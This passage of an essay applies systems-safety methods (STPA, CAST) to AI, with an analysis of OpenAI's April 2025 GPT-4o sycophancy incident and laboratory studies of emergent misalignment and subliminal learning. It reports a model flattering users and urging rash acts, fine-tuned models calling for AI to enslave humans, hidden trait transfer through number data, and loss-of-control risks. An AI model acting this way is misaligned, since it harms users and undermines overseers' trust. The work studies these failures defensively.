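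This classification differs from STPA's four forms, which describe what was wrong with an action in its context. In ordinary STPA, a filtering requirement that arrives after the product team has processed the data is "too late". In PHASE, it is a coordination failure, which is already an explanation. That may help product managers think of examples, but it brings part of STPA's fourth step into the third, and an analyst who has written "coordination failure" may be less likely to ask why it happened.

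The functional type can also hide the difference between an unsafe action and a safe one that isn't carried out properly. If the learning agent orders the right amount of insulin but a blocked tube stops it from reaching the patient, the agent's action was safe. If the agent orders too little, its action is unsafe even if the pump works perfectly. The patient gets too little insulin in both cases, but only the second gives an investigator a reason to examine the training.

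The three types of loss scenario are closer to the standard list of causes. The first is missing feedback between teams, such as between the makers and users of a data set. The second is a user's wrong mental model, which is the process model of a human controller. For instance, a physician who doesn't understand why the sepsis alarm sounded may order the wrong test. The third is a technical fault, such as a broken pump or a safety filter that misclassifies images.

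PHASE mostly associates wrong mental models with users without specialist training, but its analysis of the sepsis project includes developers who overestimate how well their model will work elsewhere or misunderstand what a variable means on the ward. Investigators should look for wrong mental models in both groups. The PHASE team also adds a fourth type of scenario, which it considers unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

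Several scenarios can combine to cause one loss. A gap in the training data might make the alarm unreliable for certain infants, and a physician who trusts the alarm too much might then miss the infection. Testing the model alone could give an acceptable average score, and reviewing the physician's decision alone might show only that they followed the alarm.

### What developers can and can't control

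The PHASE team accepts that its approach is limited because developers control the data, the design and the tests, but not what the model learns. The people the team consulted repeatedly said that they could see little of a model's internal representations (the patterns of numbers that encode what it has learned) and could do little about them.

A boundary around the trained model is therefore a poor choice. Under STPA, analysts should include the parts of a system that its designers can influence, and this boundary would leave out the choice of variables, the filters, the reward and the decision to release. An analyst who found a flaw in the model could not assign a safety constraint to anyone inside the boundary.

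Developers have some control over what a model learns if control includes indirect influence, so the claim that they have none is too strong. A carmaker that adds dusk images to its training data expects the detector to learn something about dusk, and the carmaker is often right. Controllers commonly act through processes they only partly understand. But the developers can't specify the result in advance, because they lack an accurate model of how changing the data will change the network's behaviour.

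They therefore depend heavily on feedback from testing, and a boundary around model development should include the tests. In the insulin case, the developer's control actions include writing the reward, building the simulated patients, and deciding when and how to evaluate the agent. If the developer evaluates the agent too early, or only on simulated patients who resemble the volunteers in past clinical trials, the results provide little evidence of what it has learned to do for anyone else.

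The insulin case also has a boundary around the working device, because there the agent is clearly a controller that decides how much insulin to give and when. The PHASE team found 17 unsafe control actions within this boundary, mainly ones that give the patient too much or too little insulin. It also noted that the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the agent or the pump. The agent receives only the glucose monitor's readings, so a patient who feels unwell while the monitor shows a normal level can't tell the agent.

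Five of the seven loss scenarios for the working device concern the glucose monitor or the pump and its parts. The other two are poor training of the agent and a badly designed reward, and the analyst has to trace both in the diagram of the design work. One scenario from that diagram is a reward that favours a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

The text-to-image tool needed narrower boundaries for a different reason. People can use it for almost anything, so an analyst who defined the system as "use of the tool" could not tell which hazards anyone could prevent. The team chose one task, a filmmaker producing a video for a client. The filmmaker controls the prompts and can decide not to publish an image.

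### A language tool with 13 control structures

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) applies STPA to a tool that reads weekly reports by the Aerospace Corporation's managers. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone as possible risks. A second compares the reports and flags risks that score at least 65% for similarity between customers. People then review possible problems shared by several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at launch bases.

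The analysis contains 13 control structures, each with its own controller, action and feedback. Three of the activities in the overview diagram closely match stages of a training pipeline:

| Activity | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing input data | Remove bad inputs | Which inputs are bad |
| Tuning the model | Set criteria for tuning | Training results |
| Evaluating the model | Set criteria for evaluation | Evaluation results |

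In the tuning loop, the model developer compares the false alarm rate with the rate the requirements allow and adjusts the model until it meets them. The developer's process model is the rate achieved so far. Crombie and Byrne also require a minimum rate of detecting real risks, because a tool that flags nothing would satisfy a limit on false alarms alone.

In a related requirement, they mistakenly try to limit missed risks by setting a criterion for the true negative rate, the share of harmless items that the tool correctly leaves alone. A tool that flags nothing has a true negative rate of 100% and misses every risk. The detection requirement would rule out such a tool, but a developer who received only the true negative rate requirement could meet it with a useless tool.

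The analysis produced over 100 proposed mitigations, including peer reviews during development, a check of the test data against the requirements, and continuous monitoring of the inputs. Crombie and Byrne do not report which ones the company adopted. The number of scenarios is not a good measure of the risk, since 39 of them come from applying the same three causes to each of the 13 control structures.

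One of the most useful loops starts before there are any data. The chief engineer's office, which sponsored the tool, trains managers to include bad news in their weekly reports. Neither language model can find a problem that a manager leaves out. The office's feedback is the number and source of the negative items, but a department that reports no problems may have none or may be keeping quiet about them. To tell which, the office would have to compare the reports with something else, such as customers' complaints.

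## A chatbot update released without a test for flattery

Good test results can be hard to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot ChatGPT that had done well in tests but flattered people and agreed with them too much. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Because the incident has already happened, the suitable method is CAST rather than STPA.

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes sycophancy that included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that it was not behaving as expected. Late that night they edited the system prompt,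 the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody seems to have published a CAST analysis of this incident, so the one below is original. Its events come from OpenAI's two posts, which describe activities but not job titles, so the controllers' names, responsibilities and most of their beliefs are inferences. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the frame it sets, and the frame here is limited to what OpenAI chose to publish. Deadlines or competitors may have influenced the release, but OpenAI mentions neither in the posts.

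Other researchers have used the incident to argue for better methods of investigation. *M-CARE* (2026) proposes writing up AI misbehaviour the way doctors write up clinical cases. It points out that commentators used different terms for the incident and had different theories about its cause. Investigators using CAST examine who could have prevented the behaviour and what they knew, though the method doesn't settle what to call it.

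### Five control loops

The loss is harm to a user, such as distress or a rash decision. The hazard is that the chatbot reinforces a mistaken belief or harmful impulse that it should question. OpenAI lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns but does not describe an injury, so the hazard is better established than the loss, as it was with the care algorithm. A press article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). An investigator would need the person's chat records to connect such a case with the few days this update was in use.

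The table shows the five loops that matter most.

| Loop | Controller and responsibility | Action in April 2025 | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design | Training engineers: choose rewards that lead to correct, helpful and safe answers | Added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong | Tests of each change on its own, which looked good |
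| Training | Optimiser: raise the combined reward | Made high-scoring answers more likely | The formula for the network | The reward for each answer |
| Evaluation | Evaluation managers: decide what to test before a release | Ordered the usual tests, but none for sycophancy | The usual tests would reveal a serious fault (inferred) | Experience with earlier updates (inferred) |
| Release | Release approvers: keep harmful updates from the public | Approved the update | Users liked it, and the testers' doubts were minor (inferred) | Offline tests, a trial with users, testers' remarks |
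| Use | Operations staff: correct problems after release | Edited the system prompt, then restored the old version | The update was a subtle one, until the weekend's evidence changed their minds | Usage, internal signals and user feedback |

Users' ratings entered this structure both as part of the reward in training and as part of the evidence in the trial before release. Users are not controllers of the model in the STAMP sense, because a person who rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no responsibility for the next version and doesn't see how the rating affects it.

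### Why the new reward looked safe

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it before launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. A reward based on user ratings must have looked attractive, since the ratings come from the people the product is for. OpenAI still says the signal is often useful.

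A rating is a proxy, like medical cost in the care algorithm, but a chatbot can raise its ratings by learning to please, whereas learning to predict a patient's bills doesn't change them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified calculation shows how changes can look harmless one at a time and do damage together. In the standard form of this training, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also analyses, the best trade-off between a high reward and the penalty for drifting multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. After training, it gives the flattering answer with probability

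1 / (1 + exp(d/β))

where d is the candid answer's lead in total reward. The numbers below are invented, with β = 0.1.

| Changes in the update | Lead of the candid answer, d | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 5% |
| User ratings only | 0.1 | 27% |
| Another change only | 0.1 | 27% |
| Both | −0.1 | 73% |

The model is still candid most of the time with either change alone, but it usually flatters with both. Engineers therefore need to test the combined model. OpenAI did test it, but for other qualities. If the engineers had counted flattering answers, they would have had a reason to stop after a single change, when the share of such answers had already risen from 5% to 27%.

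The primary reward signal was acting as a safety control. It is unclear from the posts whether anyone had recorded this before the update weakened it. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change, and the indicator she proposed for Moerdijk's catalyst would have a simple equivalent here. Before training, engineers could score pairs of candid and flattering answers with the new combination of rewards and see which scores higher. The braking agent's reward needed the same kind of check, comparing the scores for a slow and a fast impact.

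OpenAI's explanation could be wrong or incomplete. The company called it an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the update as an example of an incident whose cause was not obvious even to the developer, and recommends testing hypotheses about such causes. OpenAI could test its explanation by retraining the model with different combinations of the changes and counting the flattering answers. The three changes make eight combinations, including none and all, so the experiment would be large but possible.

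### What the tests measured

OpenAI says it runs four kinds of check before a release. Offline evaluations run the model on prepared sets of questions about maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Expert testers talk to the model in what staff call a "vibe check". Safety evaluations look for dangerous behaviour. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new model, and the company compares their ratings, preferences between answers and usage with those for the old model.

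The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. But the trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If users reward flattery, their ratings both train the model to flatter and improve its trial results.

Neither more users nor a closer look at vulnerable ones would have fixed this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people each rate one conversation and 20 of them are describing a reckless plan.

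| Conversations | Thumbs-up for the old model | Thumbs-up for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary ones | 686 (70%) | 735 (75%) |
| 20 about a reckless plan | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |

Approval rises most among the people whom the update puts at risk, because they enjoy hearing that their plan is brilliant. An analyst who sorted the ratings by type of conversation would therefore see the largest improvement in the most dangerous conversations. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A longer trial might have helped if some of these people had come to regret the plan and blamed the chatbot.

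The evaluation managers also had reasons for their choice of tests. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as somebody seeking help with an attack. In this incident the user means no harm and the answer may contain nothing forbidden. OpenAI also says it saw much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. The company did test answers about suicide and health, but agreeing with somebody's bad business plan falls outside those topics.

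### An evaluation as feedback and as a control action

A sycophancy score would have been feedback for the release approvers. For the evaluation managers, ordering the test would have been a control action, and the evaluators' work would have been the process they controlled. The missing evaluation therefore appears twice in the analysis:

- *The release approvers approve the update when they do not know how often it agrees with users who are wrong.* Their action is unsafe in this context, and missing feedback is one of the causes.
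- *The evaluation managers do not order a sycophancy test when an update adds users' ratings to the reward.* Their control action is missing.

Similarly, a doctor who discharges a patient from hospital without a blood count lacks feedback, and whoever should have ordered the count has omitted a control action. In a small clinic, the same doctor may have both roles. One group at OpenAI may likewise have chosen the tests and approved the release, which would make it a single controller with two control actions.

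The two entries describe one omission, so an investigator shouldn't count them as independent causes. Both are worth writing down because they lead to different questions. The investigator has to ask why the approvers were willing to decide without the score and, for the managers' entry, why nobody had put the test on the list.

The analysis also needs to cover the people who could have supplied the missing feedback. Leveson adds three management principles to the control loop: the controller has a responsibility, its control actions represent its authority, and feedback helps to hold it accountable. An investigator at OpenAI could ask who was responsible for the list of tests, whether that person had the authority to delay a launch while the evaluators built a new test, and who checked the list for gaps. If nobody was responsible for the list, the control structure lacked a controller, and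 telling the approvers to ask for more evidence would not be enough.

No developer can test for everything, so an investigator who faults the missing test risks hindsight bias, another of the traps in MIT OpenCourseWare's slides. To call the missing test an inadequate control action, the investigator needs a reason to run it that was available before the release.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were working on mirroring and emotional reliance. A fair general constraint would require either a release test for each behaviour the Model Spec discourages or a recorded decision to do without one. Managers could have applied this rule in March 2025 without knowing what would happen in April.

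The research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process. The researchers may not have known what the release team needed, or their measurements may not have been ready. OpenAI doesn't say which. The fix depends on the reason, because better coordination between the two teams would not be enough if no reliable test existed.

### No test, a misleading test and an outweighed warning

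"The evaluation failed" can describe three situations, and all of them occurred in this incident.

| Situation | In April 2025 | Causal factor | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test existed | No release test tracked sycophancy | Missing feedback for the approvers, after a missing control action by the evaluation managers | Create a test and make somebody responsible for it |
| A test misled | Offline tests of behaviour looked good, and trial users liked the update | Feedback that was wrong or about something else | Try the test on a model that is known to flatter |
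| A warning was outweighed | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | The approvers' control algorithm, with an ambiguous signal | Decide beforehand what a tester's doubt can do |

Quality control has long tested inspectors by giving them a known fault to see whether they find it. OpenAI can now check whether a proposed set of behaviour tests is misleading in the same way, by running it on the withdrawn update. If that model scores well, the tests aren't ready.

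The A/B test was probably accurate in showing that users liked the update in the short run. The mistake was to treat this as evidence that the model behaved well. The offline behaviour tests are a clearer case of inaccurate feedback, since their results were good even though the model's behaviour was not. OpenAI concluded that these tests were not broad or deep enough.

The warning is the hardest of the three to judge. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The approvers had to weigh a feeling that something was slightly wrong against favourable numbers from several sources, including a successful trial. Most people in that position would have approved the update, and they could roll it back if they were wrong. OpenAI now says the launch was the wrong call.

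How much weight the approvers should have given the testers' unease depends on how often testers voiced it. If testers had found every earlier update slightly off, and users had been happy with all of them, the approvers had a reason to discount the remark. If testers had hardly ever said it before, the remark was a valuable signal. The posts don't include a record of testers' past remarks. A company that kept one could use it to set a sensible rule for the next release, instead of resolving to listen more closely.

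The approvers could have postponed the launch for a few days and asked the testers to work out what felt off, although OpenAI presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. A tester who suspected flattery could have written a hundred prompts in which the user is plainly mistaken and counted how often the model agreed. Ordering such a test would have been a control action by the approvers, so they are partly responsible for the missing evaluation.

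### Safeguards that don't match the model

An evaluation process has to keep up with the model it evaluates. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a failure to do so in another setting. They study a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They apply STPA and two related methods, but not CAST, and they explain no accident. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. Three constraints follow from it:

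- The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy.
- If they fall short, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- If the mismatch has led to losses, the system must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the harm. The model must not resume work until somebody has validated the safeguards against its demonstrated capabilities.

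The mismatch is hard to detect because it consists of model behaviour that the tests don't cover. No score from the existing tests can reveal it, however many questions they contain. A company would see good results on every test both when its safeguards match the model and when they miss something entirely.

Information about a gap in the tests has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the list of tests. The two such sources in the GPT-4o incident were the expert testers, who talked to the model freely and noticed something before the release, and the public, who noticed it afterwards. The testers' unease was the only sign before the launch that the other tests might have a gap, and the approvers weighed it against results from those same tests.

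The hazard fits GPT-4o only if its wording changes. The update made the model flatter users more often, but earlier versions could flatter too, so the update added no new capability or autonomy. Engineers who apply the constraints to a chatbot would need to read "capabilities" as "capabilities and habits". A change of habits is easier to miss because nobody announces it as an advance.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a closer version of the problem, in which a company upgrades its agent and the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitors remain calibrated to the old model. They derive this from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is used to examine how ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can combine to cause trouble without any single failure. A chatbot update creates the same sudden mismatch if the company keeps using last year's tests.

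Their other method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, is a way to find gaps in a written plan of who controls what. They pieced together such a plan from developers' safety frameworks and other public documents. In this plan, safety executives decide on scaling up models and can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit, but the documents describe no feedback for either decision. They also don't identify anyone with the authority to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops. Carlucci and colleagues stress that both the feedback and people with that authority may exist inside the companies. OpenAI's posts give more detail about feedback, since they list what the approvers saw, but they don't identify the approvers.

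The STPA part of the paper also includes 35 general types of loss scenario, four of which resemble what happened with GPT-4o. In the first, the controller's idea of a threat leaves out the harm that occurs, as when the blocking tests mostly covered malicious users. In the second, a signal exists but is delayed or lost before it reaches the controller, which may describe the research on emotional reliance. In the third, feedback such as a rating measures a property correlated with the one that matters. In the fourth, the controller misreads an ambiguous signal, such as the testers' unease.

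This resemblance is only an analogy. A language model generated about 250 scenarios for coding agents, and a second instance of the model grouped them into the general types, so Carlucci and colleagues treat the list as a set of candidates. Investigators could still use it as a checklist to avoid stopping at the first type that fits.

The paper counts shutting down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output, as an unsafe control action. OpenAI's operations staff recognised the problem within about two days of completing the rollout, and the edited system prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. That is fast for a control loop that includes a company and its public. But OpenAI says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay exposed a great many of them. A slower rollout would have given staff the same evidence while putting fewer people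 at risk.

### Promised changes and current measurements

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. These are separate control actions, because running a test gives the approvers a score, while making the test blocking means that a bad score can stop the launch. Before April 2025, OpenAI was already working on evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a release. If it had used a sycophancy test the same way, the April update might have scored badly and still been released.

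OpenAI also promised an optional trial phase for volunteers, better offline and A/B tests, and notice of even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected little to change. Users whose chatbot suddenly approved of everything had no way of knowing that the model had changed, and might reasonably have concluded that their ideas were good. The trial phase may help less than the notices, since volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as other users.

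The first post also included a promise to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should be a better reward than a quick click, but it is still a proxy, because someone who depends on an agreeable chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time. Neither post gives a pass mark for sycophancy or identifies who would apply it. CAST's last step would require both, along with a later check that the new rule had stopped something.

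To measure sycophancy, evaluators need a definition that lets them count instances of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* counts a failure when the prompt implies a false view and the answer agrees with it. This excludes errors the model would make anyway, so evaluators don't confuse ignorance with sycophancy. It also excludes much of what OpenAI described, such as fuelling anger, where there may be no false view to agree with.

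Another approach is to challenge the model's answer and see how it responds. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. In one scenario, the small OpenAI models GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini had sycophancy scores of 0.97 and 0.83, while o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored zero. All three models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the models people use now.

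A low score on a flattery test is not always good, because it may partly reflect stubbornness rather than honesty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable endorses it. Models that defer less to users also tend to revise their answers less in response to other information.

A launch rule based on a single number can favour a model that ignores good evidence. Suppose model A adopts the user's position in 60% of cases and the reliable source's in 90%, while model B adopts them in 20% and 30%. A rule based only on the user's influence would favour B, which ignores the reliable source most of the time. A limit on false alarms alone would have had the same weakness in the Aerospace tool. Evaluators need at least two numbers, one for how often a model gives way to bad reasons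 and one for how often it accepts good ones.

Some researchers would rather change the reward than add a test. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a way of scoring answers when nobody can check the truth directly, to compare several answers from the same model. Under the paper's assumptions, and with a large enough group of answers, an honest answer gets a higher reward on average than one that repeats the user's opinion. The paper does not prove that training with this reward would make a model less sycophantic, so a developer who used it would still need to test for flattery.

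The people approving later updates have had to contend with users who want an agreeable chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 later in 2025, many people complained that it did not behave like GPT-4o, to which they had become attached, and OpenAI brought the older model back for paying users. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT that could have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. A friendly chatbot can still tell somebody that a plan is reckless, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked a response for its warmth or its sycophancy.

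## Experiments in which training had effects its designers did not foresee

The engineers who added users' ratings to ChatGPT's reward did not expect this to make the model sycophantic. Treating data curation as a control action assumes that curators can usually foresee roughly how the data will affect the model. If their predictions were no better than guesses, recommending that a team choose its data more carefully would do little good.

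Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this assumption on language models. They are laboratory studies, not accidents, and only the last, a security exercise, uses a version of STPA.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as how to make a quick buck, it gave harmful answers there too. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

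The study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two comparison data sets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Neither data set made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that a harmless purpose explains the flawed code, so the model can produce it without becoming an assistant with bad intentions.

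In the second comparison, the harmful and harmless data sets contained the same code, so a curator who inspected only the answers could not have told them apart.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer in any of these subjects, but not when trained on correct answers. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini.

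Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. Wang and colleagues found patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to such characters. Strengthening a pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar patterns in open-weight models to web documents about villains and domination, which the people who curate the fine-tuning data may never have seen.

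The fault in this loop is in the curator's process model; the optimiser worked as it should. A curator who included insecure code would have correctly predicted that the model would write insecure code, but would have missed the effect on the rest of its behaviour. In a CAST analysis, the investigator would also have to establish when the curator made the decision, because almost nobody expected this effect in 2024, but by 2026 a team could read about it in *Nature*.

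Even now, a curator could not rely on screening out harmful answers to prevent emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment after training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect.

### Replications on other models

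The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. Their score for each behaviour is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

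where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If a model was deceptive in 50% of its answers and is now deceptive in 75%, it has moved halfway to the worst possible rate and scores 0.5.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to the models' size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect damage to its competence. The Qwen model's low score may be due to the training technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In this model, LoRA did not reach much of the network. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results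 would vary between runs.

Fine-tuning on insecure code, which originally caused the effect, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across all eight models on the eight standard questions. The best-known result therefore did not replicate in these models, at least with this training method. But the same fine-tuning raised the discrimination score by 0.18, a change the standard questions did not detect.

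Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and then trained the model on good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the effect, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. However, the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A curator who thinks only about the content of the answers would have no reason to check their length.

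### Good scores on the usual questions

A team that suspects some of its data are bad might dilute them with good data. Wang and colleagues tested this with 6,000 examples in total. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but code required 75%. They also used about 120 examples of secure code to repair a model trained on insecure code, which left a misalignment rate of 0.1%. Results like Rao and colleagues' are a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a general threshold.

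The numbers also depend on the test. Dubiński and colleagues gave models the standard questions both in their usual form and with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
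| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The first row qualifies the original comparison, because the legitimate purpose did not fully protect GPT-4.1. It did protect GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with a similar cue. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the cue, so the cue alone does not explain them.

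In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were harmful, and all of those were for fish or seafood. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time.

Here the evaluation provides faulty feedback. A release team would see clean results and conclude that the dilution had worked. A better test needs information from the curators, who know what is unusual about the suspect data. If they tell the evaluators that the bad examples all involve fish, the evaluators can ask the model about fishing.

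To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models on data that included an instruction to be malicious, then removed the instruction after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training changes the model's general character less. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. But Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, could still bring out misalignment in models trained this way. A team that uses this method therefore still needs to run the tests with cues.

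### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Inspecting the data fails more completely in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

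Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. According to Nature Asia's summary of the article, students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for this condition. If two models start with the same parameters, under suitable assumptions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

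The curator's filter did what its designers intended, and a person who read every remaining number would have found nothing about cats. Inspecting the data gives inadequate feedback because the evidence is not visible in individual examples. An investigator would learn more by asking which model generated the data and whether that model and the student came from the same base model. Somebody has to record this when the data are made, because nobody can determine it from the numbers alone.

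It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and in their other models it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the test began with the same standing instruction as the training, but in 12.9% without that instruction. Nature Asia adds that the original study used simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and that it is unclear how more complex ones would transfer.

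Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. They got the effect in a small research model, Pythia-160M, while training all its parameters. They also found some transfer between different models. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's preference was stronger than any comparison student's, and the typical gain in those runs.

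| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is strong only when the teacher and student share a model, but a weaker effect can occur when they don't. Using a different model as the teacher would therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

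Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred with the same frequencies. In Pythia, these random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. Comparing the number frequencies in such data with those of an ordinary model might therefore expose a biased teacher, although the random lists passed on only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Other researchers look for the signal in the order of the numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes one explanation, in which the signal lies at the points where teachers with different biases would choose different continuations.

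Routine training settings may also matter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) links stronger subliminal learning to regularisation, techniques that engineers normally use to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Tan and colleagues saw early signs that their added instructions can block the transfer.

### A few poisoned documents in a large collection

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the data themselves. In data poisoning, an outsider adds documents to a training set to change the model. The outsider may be trying to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

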